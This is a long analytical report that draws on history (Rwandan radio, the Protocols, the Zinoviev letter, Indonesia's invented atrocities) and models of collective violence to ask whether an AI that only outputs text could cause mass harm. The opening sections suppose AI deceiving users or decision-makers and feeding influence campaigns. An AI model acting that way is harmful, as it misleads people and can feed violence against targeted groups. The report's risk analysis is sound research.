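# Historical Cases Where Text Alone Led to Mass Violence or State Crisis, and What They Imply for AI That Only Outputs Text

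## What it means for text alone to cause mass harm

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM named specific people and places in and around the capital, Kigali, and attacks on them followed. An AI model without tools can only print words on a screen, which puts it in much the same position as a radio broadcaster.

For centuries, people have blamed massacres, wars and political crises on forged documents, false intelligence reports, radio incitement and rumours. These cases bear on the assumption that an AI with no tools or machines under its control cannot cause a catastrophe, because nothing happens until a person acts on its words.

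Some recent work comes close to this assumption. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, writes that faulty AI agents limited to reasoning tools "can deceive users, but not act themselves". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes the move from text generators to tool-using agents as a move from epistemic risk (wrong information) to instrumental risk (harmful actions). Both are right that tools add a way of doing harm, and neither claims that text is harmless. The assumption goes further by treating the absence of tools as a safeguard in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject this, arguing that a model that only produces text has fewer direct means of action, but its influence can still be substantial if people or software act on its output.

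History is relevant because pamphleteers and broadcasters, like an AI that only outputs text, depended on other people to act. It is uncertain how reliably those people check, hesitate and refuse. One clear case in which they failed to would disprove the claim that text alone cannot cause mass harm, but it would not show how often to expect such a failure. A case in which a station moved a militia to act is also little evidence about a chatbot unless the chatbot's readers include people who control militias.

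AI systems that only output text are also less typical than they were. Stein classified 177,436 public tools for AI agents and found that tools for acting on the world, such as sending emails or editing files, rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. This suggests that withholding tools is increasingly a choice developers make. However, the figures are based on downloads and exclude plain chatbots, so they do not show that people have stopped using AI just to read its answers.

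### Terms

"Text alone" means words, written or read aloud, whose author takes no physical part in the harm. Mass harm still requires other people to pass the words on and act on them, so the term does not imply that the words were enough to cause it. The Dangerous Speech Project, a group that studies speech capable of inspiring violence, says in its practical guide that such speech always needs both inflammatory content and a susceptible audience.

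An output-only system is an AI that returns text to readers and has no tools, accounts or machines to act with. It is still output-only if a user copies its answer and posts it online, but it stops being output-only if an operator connects it to software that carries out whatever it writes, even though the model produces the same text.

Mass violence means the killing or serious injury of many people by a crowd, a militia, an army or a state. The Dangerous Speech Project also restricts "violence" to direct physical harm, because such harm is easier to measure and agree on. It adds that usually only a small proportion of a society commits the violence, while many more people condone it. A text can do damage by influencing that larger group.

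A state crisis is a sudden threat to a government's survival, its peace with another state or its basic functions. An established definition for crises between states comes from *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), which counts a foreign policy crisis when a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. Because these conditions all depend on what leaders perceive, a false report can in principle produce a crisis before any troops move.

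The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. In an earlier version of the data, which ran to 1994, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld identified 109 one-sided crises, in which one state believed it was in crisis because of an adversary's verbal or physical act, but the adversary did not believe itself to be in crisis. The figure includes both kinds of act, so it is not a count of crises that words created. These cases do show that two governments can disagree about whether they are in a crisis.

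This report counts radio speech as text because a listener could write the words down, and because the words can reach people without the speaker being present. However, Li (2004) argues that RTLM's presenters exploited the medium to build a relationship with and among their listeners, and a transcript loses much of that. Evidence from radio may therefore overstate what the same words would do in print. But many AI systems now speak, and the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a study in which people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

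Images and video are boundary cases. The Dangerous Speech Project includes images in its definition, and its founder, Susan Benesch, told Angwin (2023), in *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech*, that even the colour of a T-shirt can qualify. But a picture can pass for proof in a way that a sentence cannot, and a system that makes videos outputs more than text. Pictures fall within this report's subject when the accompanying words are mainly responsible for the harm, as with a genuine photograph of a burned house and a false caption about who burned it.

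### Five roles a text can play

Words can contribute to mass harm in quite different ways, and a single document can do so in more than one of them.

| Role | What the text does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Changes what a person believes or wants | Newspaper readers come to believe that a minority is planning to attack them |
| Mobilisation | Moves people who already agree to act | Men who have long hated their neighbours hear that the time has come, and leave the house |
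| Coordination | Lets many people act together, because each knows that the others have heard the same message | Everyone in a town hears the same meeting place on the radio |
| Deceiving a decision-maker | Gives a false picture to someone who can order the use of force | A president reads a mistaken report of an attack and orders a strike |
| Pretext | Justifies an act that its users already wanted | A government that has already chosen war publishes a forged letter to explain it |

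Persuasion is the hardest way for text to cause violence, because it has to change someone's mind. Text can coordinate people without changing what they think of the victims. Someone who is willing to join a riot but afraid of turning up alone only needs to learn that others are coming. Yanagizawa (2009) modelled RTLM partly in this way, as a noisy public signal about the net benefits of taking part in violence.

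A text meant to deceive a decision-maker may need only one reader. The assumption that people will stop a text from causing harm is weakest in this case, because the only person in a position to stop it may be an official with a misleading document and an hour to respond. A text used as a pretext contributes least to the harm, since those who want a pretext can usually find another.

These differences limit what research on AI can show, because most experiments on AI and influence measure persuasion. If they found that AI persuades poorly, that would be reassuring about newspaper readers who haven't yet formed a view, but much less reassuring about a crowd that already agrees and is waiting to be told when and where to act.

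Technical instructions, such as a recipe for a weapon, are also text, but they give know-how to a reader who already intends harm. They raise separate questions about materials and expertise.

Sources disagree about whether the harm a text can do depends on its context. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) treats content harm as a function of the output alone, written *h*(out(*a*)), where out(*a*) is the text a model emits. On this view, the same disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it and whatever system surrounds it. This may be adequate for leaked secrets, but it works badly for violence between groups. According to the Dangerous Speech Project, the same words can be highly inflammatory or benign depending on who says them, to whom and in what circumstances. If so, a filter that checks only the words lacks much of the information needed to judge them.

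### The counterfactual question

In any of these roles, the effect of a text is the violence that occurred, *V*₁, minus the violence that would have occurred without the text, *V*₀. As a share of all the violence that occurred, the effect is (*V*₁ − *V*₀)/*V*₁.

If *V*₀ is zero, or too small to count as mass violence, the text was a necessary condition for the mass violence. If *V*₀ is smaller than *V*₁ but still large, the text was a contributing cause that made the violence worse, but mass violence would have happened anyway. If the two are equal, the text made no difference to the scale, though it may have changed the date or the victims. A pure pretext usually belongs in this last group.

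A text can be necessary for part of an event without being necessary for the whole. The Journalist's Resource, summarising a statistical study of Rwanda, reports an estimate that RTLM's broadcasts account for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of participation in the genocide. If that is right, tens of thousands of people would not have taken part without the station, but the genocide could still have happened, since nine tenths of the participation would have remained.

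For safety purposes, the weaker relation is often enough to worry about. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines how several AI-related harms might together cause a catastrophe. Bales notes that one could also require that the catastrophe would not have occurred without the interactions between these harms. He keeps the weaker claim but concentrates on cases where the harms make a catastrophe much worse or more likely. A text that would raise a massacre's death toll by a tenth is worth preventing, whatever else caused the massacre.

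Nobody ever observes *V*₀, and its size depends on which speech is assumed to be absent. If only a single broadcast is removed, the station keeps broadcasting. If the whole station is removed, others remain; in Rwanda the state broadcaster also reached the whole country. Benesch argues in *Dangerous speech* that hateful speech affects people gradually, cumulatively and through repetition. Removing any one article or broadcast may therefore make little difference, even if removing all of them would make a large one.

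If a propagandist could have written the same leaflet in an afternoon without an AI system, the system contributed little, however much damage the leaflet did. Researchers who study AI and weapons have to judge how much the AI contributes. Bengio and colleagues describe "uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task with an AI model and with a baseline, such as internet access alone.

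The phrase "led to" can therefore mislead. "The letter led to the war" means at least that the letter made a difference, and many readers will take it to mean that there would have been no war without it. Often the record shows only that the letter came first. Even when a text named its targets, it can be unclear whether the violence would have happened anyway. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus finds strong evidence of a direct link between RTLM's naming of people and places and the attacks on them, but says "we may not know" whether those attacks would have happened without the broadcasts.

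Selecting cases by their outcome also makes it harder to show that a text caused violence. An investigator who works backwards from a massacre will very often find hateful texts, but their presence proves little without a comparison to peaceful towns, where the same search might turn up similar texts. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum points out that ordinary hate speech occurs daily throughout the world and is rarely accompanied by violence.

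The Dangerous Speech Project goes further, holding that we generally cannot know that speech caused violence unless someone forced others to commit it under a credible threat of death, so it defines dangerous speech by the risk of violence. Its claim about causation seems right for individual killers, whose motives are mixed and partly hidden, but it is too pessimistic about large groups. If villages that could receive a broadcast saw more violence than otherwise similar villages that could not, a researcher can estimate the broadcast's effect without knowing which individuals it influenced.

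### What each kind of evidence can show

Almost all the evidence about words and mass violence comes from cases that did not involve AI, and most of the evidence about AI comes from nonviolent settings. Each kind of evidence applies to only some of the questions above.

Archives can show who wrote a document, whether it was forged, who received it and when. They are especially useful for exposing pretexts, because an order to attack that is dated before the letter that supposedly provoked it cannot have been a response to that letter. They are much less useful for learning how ordinary readers understood a text. Official inquiries are the natural source on deceived decision-makers, because they may have access to secret papers and can question the officials who used them. However, the government under examination may have set the inquiry's terms.

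Trials establish what the accused said or published, and defence lawyers can challenge the evidence. But trials are held to decide guilt, and a court can convict someone of incitement without estimating *V*₀, so a conviction doesn't show whether the text had a large or small effect.

Transcripts of broadcasts show what listeners could have heard, but not how many people heard it, who responded, how they understood the words or whether the broadcasts coincided with the violence. Straus complains that much writing on Rwanda leaves these questions open. Interviews with perpetrators can fill some of the gaps, but Straus warns that convicted killers may lie, and the Dangerous Speech Project observes that even an honest killer may not fully understand why he did it.

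A natural experiment uses chance differences in exposure in place of random assignment. Yanagizawa used Rwanda's hills, which blocked the radio signal to some villages but not others. Such a study can estimate *V*₁ − *V*₀ directly, as an average over many places. The estimate is valid only if the hills were not otherwise related to violence, after accounting for obvious differences between villages. The study also measures whether a signal could arrive, not whether anyone was listening. Finally, the researcher has to account for spillover, meaning effects on people who never received the message but met others who had.

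Controlled experiments assign people to messages at random, which removes most doubt about cause. Researchers can't ethically do this with incitement to murder, so they study milder outcomes. According to Bengio and colleagues, studies of AI persuasion generally compare people's stated agreement with a claim before and after they read an AI's text or talk with it. In these settings, AI is often at least as effective as people who are not expert persuaders. This is good evidence that AI can change stated beliefs, but reporting a new opinion in a survey is a much smaller step than joining a mob.

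Observing AI in use comes closest to real conditions. Companies investigate influence campaigns that use their models, and public databases collect incident reports. These sources can show that something has happened at least once, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because victims and institutions may not report it. They are also a poor basis for estimating *V*₀, because incident reports seldom include a comparison group.

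## Models of how a message turns into collective violence

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, argued that two crowds with almost identical opinions can behave in opposite ways, so we can't safely infer from a riot that most of the rioters were angry, or that something they had read or heard made them so.

### Thresholds

The sociologist Granovetter models choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, where the costs and benefits depend on how many others join. A large riot is safer for each rioter because the police are less likely to arrest any one of them. A person's threshold is the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before he joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone.

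Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

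More generally, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share rioting at time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

In this model, a message can spread a riot by lowering people's thresholds. In the second crowd, a leaflet that lowers one person's threshold from 2 to 1 turns a riot of one into a riot of 100. If everyone but the instigator had a threshold of at least 10, the same leaflet would have no effect. A false report of how many people are rioting can also spread a riot, without changing anyone's threshold. If the second crowd hears that two people are already rioting, the two people with threshold 2 join in, and the rest follow.

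Granovetter found similar jumps in a less artificial crowd, whose thresholds followed a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25. As he increased the spread, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed about 12.2. Under his formula, a standard deviation of 12 produces about four rioters, but if everyone's threshold were half a point lower, nearly everyone would join. A survey of the crowd's opinions would probably miss such a small change.

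Chance makes prediction harder still. Granovetter imagines crowds of 100 forming at random in a city where thresholds are spread as evenly as in the first crowd. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. Another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so over half the crowds produce at most one rioter. Friendships also affect who joins. If people give friends' behaviour twice the weight of strangers', someone with a threshold of 50% will join when only 48 of 100 people are rioting, provided that 15 of the 20 people he knows there are among them. But in simulations of the first crowd, friendships usually stopped the riot from spreading beyond a single person.

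If this is right, the same broadcast could add 99 rioters in one town and none in the next, and no one could tell from its wording which town would get the riot. The people who join late may never have heard the broadcast, which is one possible explanation for the spillover in studies of Rwandan radio.

Granovetter accepts that his model in effect fails where most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because people are then not responding to one another. He borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which pedestrians all open their umbrellas because it has started to rain. Similarly, if listeners attacked at the same rate whether or not their neighbours did, they would be responding to the broadcast and not to one another. This is hard to test because thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and working them out afterwards from the order in which people joined explains little. Granovetter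 describes one attempt by David Dozier, who studied the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. The threshold model beat standard methods only when Dozier could explain more than half of the variation in individual thresholds, and nobody is likely to know that much about a crowd in advance.

In this model, a leaflet's effect depends more on when it is read and by whom than on how many people read it. Lowering one person's threshold from 90 to 80 has no effect if the riot stops at one person.

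### Common knowledge

Unlike the people in Granovetter's square, people at home can't see who has joined, so they need some other reason to expect others to join them. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, argues that people need common knowledge of a message to coordinate. Each person must know that the others have received it, know that the others know this, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts common knowledge with mutual knowledge. With mutual knowledge, every student in a class may know that the teacher will be late while each thinks she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows.

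Chwe's clearest example comes from the 1996 Republican presidential primary. Callers for Bob Dole's campaign made more than ten thousand calls to Iowa voters, attacking a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that a person watching a commercial knows that others are watching it too, whereas a person answering the phone has little idea whether anyone else got the call. This difference remains even if the calls reach more people than the commercial does.

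He thinks governments act on the same distinction. Censors concentrate on public communication, such as meetings, flags and graffiti. When Egypt's government tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots broke out. It later made the loaves gradually smaller instead. Each buyer could notice a smaller loaf without knowing whether anyone else had noticed.

Experiments support the basic claim. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they got only if the partner chose the same. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or each learned separately. CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, describes a field experiment with a radio soap opera, which seemed to have an effect only when people heard it over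 a village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. Neither experiment involved anything as dangerous as joining a mob, where people might want much stronger assurance that others would join.

*Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found that people can recognize common knowledge without thinking through endless layers of "she knows that he knows". When participants read about two characters who witnessed an event in each other's presence, they were on average 87.7% certain that the characters knew about the event, and still 72.5% certain about beliefs nested six levels deep. However, when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, participants still judged endlessly nested beliefs justified 23.3% of the time. Private messages may therefore sometimes coordinate people who wrongly assume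 that everyone received one.

If private delivery of the same words to the same people produced just as much joint action, that would count against Chwe's account. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) suggests another test. People's positions in a social network, especially how closely their contacts know one another, predict success in tasks that require common knowledge. The pattern differs from the one expected if a practice spreads by contagion. Records of who joined a riot and who knew whom could therefore help show whether common knowledge or contagion better explains it.

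What matters about a text here is whether it is public. A chatbot's answer to one user, however well written, is private like the telephone call until someone publishes it. But publicity can also help the intended victims. Chwe cites the philosopher Michel Foucault on public executions, where the authorities gathered crowds to terrify them, but the crowds sometimes rescued the condemned. A public call to violence likewise warns the people it targets.

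### Fear of attack

Granovetter takes people's preferences as given, and Chwe explains how people act together but not why they would choose violence. In their 1999 chapter *The Rationality of Fear*, the political scientists Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast asked why citizens who prefer peace come to support ethnic war. Wikisum's *De Figueiredo and Weingast*, an unsigned student summary that quotes the chapter, lists three conditions: leaders with a weak hold on power, fear among citizens, and uncertainty about who is really behind the violence.

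Kaufman (2006), in *Symbolic Politics or Rational Choice?*, describes a model in which a leader who fears losing power provokes conflict with another group, hoping to shift politics to an issue that favours him. Citizens see the violence but are unsure who provoked it. They become more worried that the other group is dangerous, and support aggression because they think it will do them less harm than facing an attack unprepared.

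A simplified calculation shows why striking first can look rational. Let *p* be the probability that the other group will attack, *L* the loss if it attacks while one's own side is unprepared, and *W* the loss from striking first. If striking first removes the danger, it looks worthwhile when *pL* > *W*. If a massacre (*L*) would be ten times as bad as a war (*W*), any probability of attack above 10% is enough.

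Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 5% chance of an attack. She then reads a report that is four times as likely to appear when an attack is planned as when none is. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her estimate rises to about 17%. A false report can therefore give her a reason to support striking first even though she still thinks an attack is unlikely. But if she knows that her leaders would publish such a report whether or not an attack was planned, her estimate stays at 5%.

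Wikisum gives the example of Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader during the break-up of Yugoslavia. Croatia's actions appeared to confirm his claims about Croats, and ordinary Serbs became more afraid. They would have been less afraid if they had known for certain that he was trying to incite the Croats. A false warning can create its own evidence when the accused group arms in self-defence and its weapons look like preparations for an attack.

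Kaufman tested the model against Sudan's civil war, which restarted in 1983, and the Rwandan war and genocide of 1994. He agrees that leaders provoked the violence in both countries. But he finds that violence was not their best way of keeping power, that it predictably made them lose power, and that public uncertainty about their intentions was not an important reason people supported them. The last finding is the most serious problem for the model, because a false report works in the model only if the public has that uncertainty. He argues instead that politicians mobilised people with emotional symbols and existing myths about the enemy.

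This is a serious challenge, but Kaufman was defending his own theory and chose two cases that ended in extreme violence. He acknowledges that hostile myths are common while ethnic violence is rare. Fearon and Laitin's *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity* (2000) reviewed a wider set of case studies and found that most showed elites provoking ethnic violence to gain or keep power. That supports de Figueiredo and Weingast's account of leaders, but it doesn't show why citizens follow them.

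People may also act on fear with less calculation than the inequality implies. In *The Psychology of Threat in Intergroup Conflict*, McDoom uses the Rwandan case to argue that threats mobilise people through group emotions, especially fear, which polarise attitudes between groups. If so, a vivid report might mobilise readers even when it gives them little reason to revise their estimate of the danger.

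The rational version would be hard to defend if many people supported an attack while knowing that their own side had staged the provocation, or took part without expecting the other group to attack. If it is right, credibility matters more than reach, because a false report persuades people only if they think such a report is more likely when the threat is real than when it isn't. Timing matters too, because a warning is most useful to a leader just before events that could confirm it.

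### The supply of hatred

Leaders don't always gain from false stories, and listeners can sometimes check them. Glaeser (2005), in *The Political Economy of Hatred*, models the choices of both groups. Politicians first decide whether to spread a story that a minority is dangerous. Members of the majority then hear it and decide whether to investigate and whether to protect themselves by avoiding the minority. An election follows, after which the minority may or may not do harm.

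Let *θ* be the initial probability that the minority is dangerous, and *φ* the probability that politicians will spread a false story if the minority is harmless. A listener who hears the story and doesn't check it puts the probability of danger at *θ*/[*θ* + *φ*(1 − *θ*)]. If *θ* is 10% and *φ* is 50%, the listener's estimate is about 18%.

Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than *r* × *φ*(1 − *θ*)/[*θ* + *φ*(1 − *θ*)], where *r* is the cost of avoiding the minority. With the same numbers, this is about 82% of *r*. Among people who fear enough harm to make avoidance worthwhile, a shopkeeper who would lose $1,000 by turning away minority customers should spend up to about $820 to learn the truth, while someone who would lose only $5 should spend up to about $4. Wanting to vote well also gives people little reason to check, because one vote won't decide the election.

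Frequent lying also leads listeners to discount true stories, because they come to expect false ones. Glaeser suggests this may help explain why some voters dismissed Winston Churchill's warnings about the Nazis after the false anti-German propaganda of the First World War.

Politicians gain from hatred of a minority when their policies would hurt that minority more than their opponents' policies would. So politicians who oppose redistribution have reason to spread hateful stories about poor minorities, and those who support it have reason to spread them about rich minorities. Minorities with little voting power are especially vulnerable. Rivals can respond by turning voters against the politician who spreads hatred, but this works less well once many people already hate the minority, so a delayed response is weaker.

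Glaeser applies the model to the American South. The Populists, a movement that wanted to redistribute income from rich to poor, initially sought Black support, and their conservative opponents responded with racial hatred. After 1900, the Populists adopted anti-Black policies themselves, which removed the difference between the parties. Stories in the *Atlanta Constitution* about murders and rapes attributed to Black people had become more common since the Civil War, but began to decline around the same time. This fits the model, though Glaeser had no figures on actual murders to compare with the newspaper's coverage. Less propaganda also doesn't mean that a minority is better off, since in this case it declined because both sides had accepted discrimination.

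The model would look wrong if politicians spent heavily on stories about a minority that their rivals treated no better than they did, or if people who dealt with the minority every day believed the stories as readily as people who never met its members. The second test is less clear because an earlier version of Glaeser's paper makes an exception for contact that is mainly abusive.

In Glaeser's model, the features of a text that matter most are a hidden source and a low cost of reaching listeners. Glaeser also says that hateful stories gain their power from repetition, but his model contains only a single message, so it doesn't establish this. Cheaper communication has an uncertain effect because it helps a story spread but can also make it easier to check. AI's effect would be uncertain for the same reason, since it could help a propagandist write and a reader investigate.

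In Glaeser's model, the majority can avoid the minority and vote against the minority's interests, but the model doesn't include a decision to kill. This omission matters because organised hatred can grow without more violence. *Hate Groups and Hate Crime* reports that the number of American hate groups per head rose by 25% between 2002 and 2008, but hate crime did not rise with it.

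## Forged and fabricated documents in the archives

In Glaeser's model, politicians get the most from a hateful story when its source stays hidden. Historians can sometimes use archives to find that source decades later, and learn what the people who spread the story knew about it. In the four cases below, many of those people knew the text was false or didn't care whether it was. This matters because fact-checking only restrains people who would stop if they knew the truth.

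### The Protocols of the Elders of Zion

The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* are supposedly the record of secret meetings at which Jewish leaders planned to take over the world. *Znamya*, a far-right newspaper in St Petersburg, first printed them in instalments in August and September 1903.

The Protocols are easy to confuse with a different falsehood spread by the same publisher. Pavel Krushevan, who published *Znamya*, also ran the newspaper *Bessarabets* in Kishinev (now Chișinău, Moldova). Earlier in 1903, *Bessarabets* ran articles suggesting that Jews had murdered a Christian boy in a nearby town. This was a version of the blood libel, the medieval accusation that Jews kill Christian children for their blood. At Easter that April, mobs in Kishinev killed 49 Jews.

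The pogrom took place about four months before *Znamya* began its serial, so there is little reason to think that the Protocols played any part in it. The blood libel concerned a recent death, and its readers lived close to the people it accused, whereas the Protocols described a plot against the whole world. The timing of the *Bessarabets* articles fits the view that they helped start the riot, but it doesn't show how many people would have rioted without them.

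Hagemeister (2008), in *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, dates the Protocols' international success to 1920, when Russian émigrés took them to western Europe and the United States. The first German edition appeared that January, and six editions had sold out by the end of the year. In May, an editorial in *The Times* of London asked whether the Protocols were a forgery and, if so, "whence comes the uncanny note of prophecy". The newspaper judged the text partly by how well it seemed to fit recent events, which is a poor test of who wrote it.

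In August 1921, the *Times* correspondent Philip Graves showed that the forged Protocols were plagiarised from an old French satire on Napoleon III by Maurice Joly. A Russian monarchist in Constantinople had given him a copy of the satire.

Graves did not identify the forger, and according to Hagemeister we still don't know who fabricated the Protocols, when or why. The usual story is that the Russian secret police had them written in Paris on the orders of Piotr Rachkovskii, the head of its foreign branch. It depends heavily on two unreliable witnesses. Catherine Radziwill, a princess with several convictions for fraud and forgery, said an agent showed her the newly finished manuscript in the winter of 1904–5, but *Znamya* had printed it more than a year earlier. Alexandre du Chayla, a French count, said he saw the manuscript in a Russian monastery in 1909. He later wrote in support of the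 blood libel during a notorious trial in Kiev, and he bargained with Jewish organisations over the price of his information.

Du Chayla's story became the standard account at a trial in Bern between 1933 and 1935. Swiss Jewish communities had sued local Nazis who distributed the Protocols, hoping to prove that the text was fake. They agreed to follow du Chayla's version and paid him 4,000 Swiss francs to appear. The historian Boris Nikolaevskii, who helped coordinate the case, was convinced that Rachkovskii had nothing to do with the Protocols, but he did not present his findings because he thought they would harm the campaign against Hitler.

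The Bern court ruled for the plaintiffs. An appeal court overturned the convictions in 1937, ruling that the law on indecent literature did not cover political writing, but this did not rehabilitate the Protocols. The trial judge was right that the document was a fake, but the proceedings also lent authority to a doubtful story about who had faked it, which shows one of the limits of legal evidence.

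Norman Cohn's *Warrant for Genocide* (1967) is a major reason the Protocols are regarded as a cause of the Holocaust. Cohn argued that the myth of a Jewish world conspiracy, which the Protocols did much to spread, gave the Nazis a justification for murder, because they could present killing Jews as self-defence against a supposed plot to enslave everyone else.

Hagemeister says that Cohn did essentially no independent research and relied on du Chayla in key passages. Cohn's wife, Vera, agreed in a letter to Nikolaevskii that du Chayla was a swindler, but she thought his description so picturesque that it would be a shame to omit it. This damages Cohn's account of where the Protocols came from, but leaves open his argument about their effects.

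In *Believing in "inner Truth"*, Bytwerk (2015) finds that most leading Nazis realised the Protocols were spurious. They used the book to promote a conspiracy theory they already believed, and said its authorship was irrelevant if it expressed an "inner truth". Sources differ about Hitler. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum states he knew the Protocols were not factual, while a note published online by Calvin University about the 1938 Nazi edition says he took them seriously. Both could be true if he thought the fake document described a real conspiracy.

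If Bytwerk is right, the Protocols did not persuade the men who ordered the Holocaust, who would probably have ordered it without the book. For them it was closer to a pretext than a cause. It may have had more influence on ordinary party members and on people who merely tolerated persecution, but their reasons are much harder to establish.

### The Zinoviev letter

Many in Britain's Labour Party blamed their defeat in the October 1924 general election on a forged letter. Its supposed author was Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Comintern, the Soviet body that promoted revolution abroad. In it, he appeared to tell British Communists to press for ratification of two treaties with the Soviet Union and to increase their propaganda in the armed forces.

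Ministers received the Zinoviev letter through their own intelligence service, as Western governments later received forged papers about uranium from Niger before the invasion of Iraq. The Spectator's *The Zinoviev Letter*, a review of a book by the historian Gill Bennett, traces its route. The Secret Intelligence Service's station in Riga, Latvia, sent a translation to London, where it arrived on 9 October, the day after Labour's prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, lost a vote of confidence. Someone then leaked copies to the *Daily Mail*, which published the story on 25 October, four days before the election.

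The *Mail* sold nearly two million copies a day. According to Lexden's *Red scare*, the *Mail*'s editor also gave the letter to rival newspapers the day before he published it, so readers of almost any paper saw the story the same morning. The Foreign Office had sent the Soviet embassy a formal protest and released it to the press, which made the letter look authentic.

Nobody has produced the original letter, and only copies of copies survive. Bennett, a former chief historian of the Foreign Office, investigated the letter at the request of Robin Cook, the foreign secretary. Lexden quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the letter was probably not genuine and that Ivan Pokrovsky, an anti-Soviet Russian agent, may well have forged it. British intelligence officers in Riga may have known about the forgery or even helped.

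The Independent, in *Official*, summarised Bennett's findings more strongly, reporting that British intelligence chiefs probably knew the letter was a fake. According to The Spectator, her book finds no evidence of a conspiracy by the intelligence services or the Foreign Office, though some individuals in London neither knew nor cared whether the letter was forged. In her later essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter*, she says nobody has proved who wrote it, but that right-wing interests undoubtedly leaked and manipulated it.

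Bennett does not think the letter cost Labour the election. The Conservatives had been split over free trade in 1923, but had since reunited and "were always going to win". Labour gained a million votes but lost 40 seats, finishing with 151 to the Conservatives' 412. Even if the letter had caused all 40 losses and the Conservatives had gained every one of those seats, they would still have won by 372 to 191 without it.

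The letter may have had more effect on the size of the Conservative majority. The Liberals lost 118 seats, and Lexden thinks the letter helped drive their more nervous supporters to the Conservatives. But Labour's opponents had plenty of other material to use against the party. Earlier that month, the *Mail* claimed that six cabinet ministers had accepted Russian jewels hidden in chocolates. According to *‘Implacable Enemies’?*, a study of Labour's relations with the intelligence services in the 1920s, a few intelligence officials also leaked sensitive information to discredit prominent Labour figures in the years before and after the affair.

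A genuine letter might have worked just as well. British Online Archives quotes Bennett's remark that "Zinoviev wrote letters like this all the time". If so, the forgery's content added little and mattered much less than its timing.

### Invented atrocities in Indonesia

Early on 1 October 1965, junior officers calling themselves the 30th September Movement had six Indonesian generals and a lieutenant kidnapped and killed. The killers threw the bodies down a well at Lubang Buaya, on the edge of Jakarta. Major General Suharto defeated the movement within about a day, and the army blamed the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI). IPT 1965, a citizens' tribunal on the killings that followed, accepts that several senior PKI leaders were involved in the plot, but finds that the hundreds of thousands of communists who later died knew nothing about it.

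Suharto ordered autopsies, which five doctors carried out on the evening of 4 October. On 7 October, an army newspaper reported that General Yani's eyes had been gouged out. Three days later, another reported that some victims had lost their genitals. The army press then blamed members of Gerwani, a women's organisation linked to the PKI. By November, the army was distributing a confession in which a 15-year-old described a hundred women attacking the generals with razors and penknives.

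The scholar Benedict Anderson found the autopsy reports years later in the appendix to a trial record, which the Indonesian authorities had sent to Cornell University in 1976, according to The Conversation. Anderson published a translation in 1987. The doctors found no gouged eyes or damaged genitals. Gunshots had killed six of the seven men, and the seventh had apparently died of a stab wound, perhaps from a bayonet.

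The Indonesian magazine Tempo reports that the doctors attributed the condition of the eyes to decomposition. A witness at the well might therefore have made an honest mistake, but that doesn't explain why the army press repeated and embellished the story for two months. Anderson thought Suharto had probably received the doctors' findings at once.

In the following months, soldiers and civilian militias killed many people, with estimates ranging from 100,000 to 1 million, according to Zurbuchen. Estimates at the time also varied. President Sukarno's was 87,000, while the British ambassador suggested 400,000. The Swedish ambassador, who toured Java in early 1966, called the 400,000 figure "a very serious under-estimate".

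Indonesians had few ways to check the army's story. *Down to the Very Roots* (Robinson, 2017) describes how the army closed almost every newspaper it did not control within a day of the murders. It warned editors that it would treat critics of its campaign as allies of the PKI. British officials helped spread the story by sending reports, taken largely from the Indonesian military press, from their embassy in Jakarta to colleagues in Singapore, who passed them to foreign journalists. Indonesian media then repeated the journalists' stories as if foreign reporters had confirmed them. On 12 December, Sukarno told journalists that the doctors had found no such mutilations, but by then the killings had been going on for about two months.

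Robinson's comparison of regions is the best evidence on what would have happened without the propaganda. The army's message spread across the country by radio, in newspapers and at rallies, but the timing and scale of the killings varied by region. In Aceh, where the commanders were hostile to the PKI and had enough loyal troops, the killings began almost immediately. In West Java, the commander was also strongly anticommunist but chose mass arrests, and relatively few people died. Bali had almost no killings for two months. They began after the removal of a governor and a military commander who had held them back, and rose sharply when para-commandos arrived in December. About 80,000 people died there in a little over three months.

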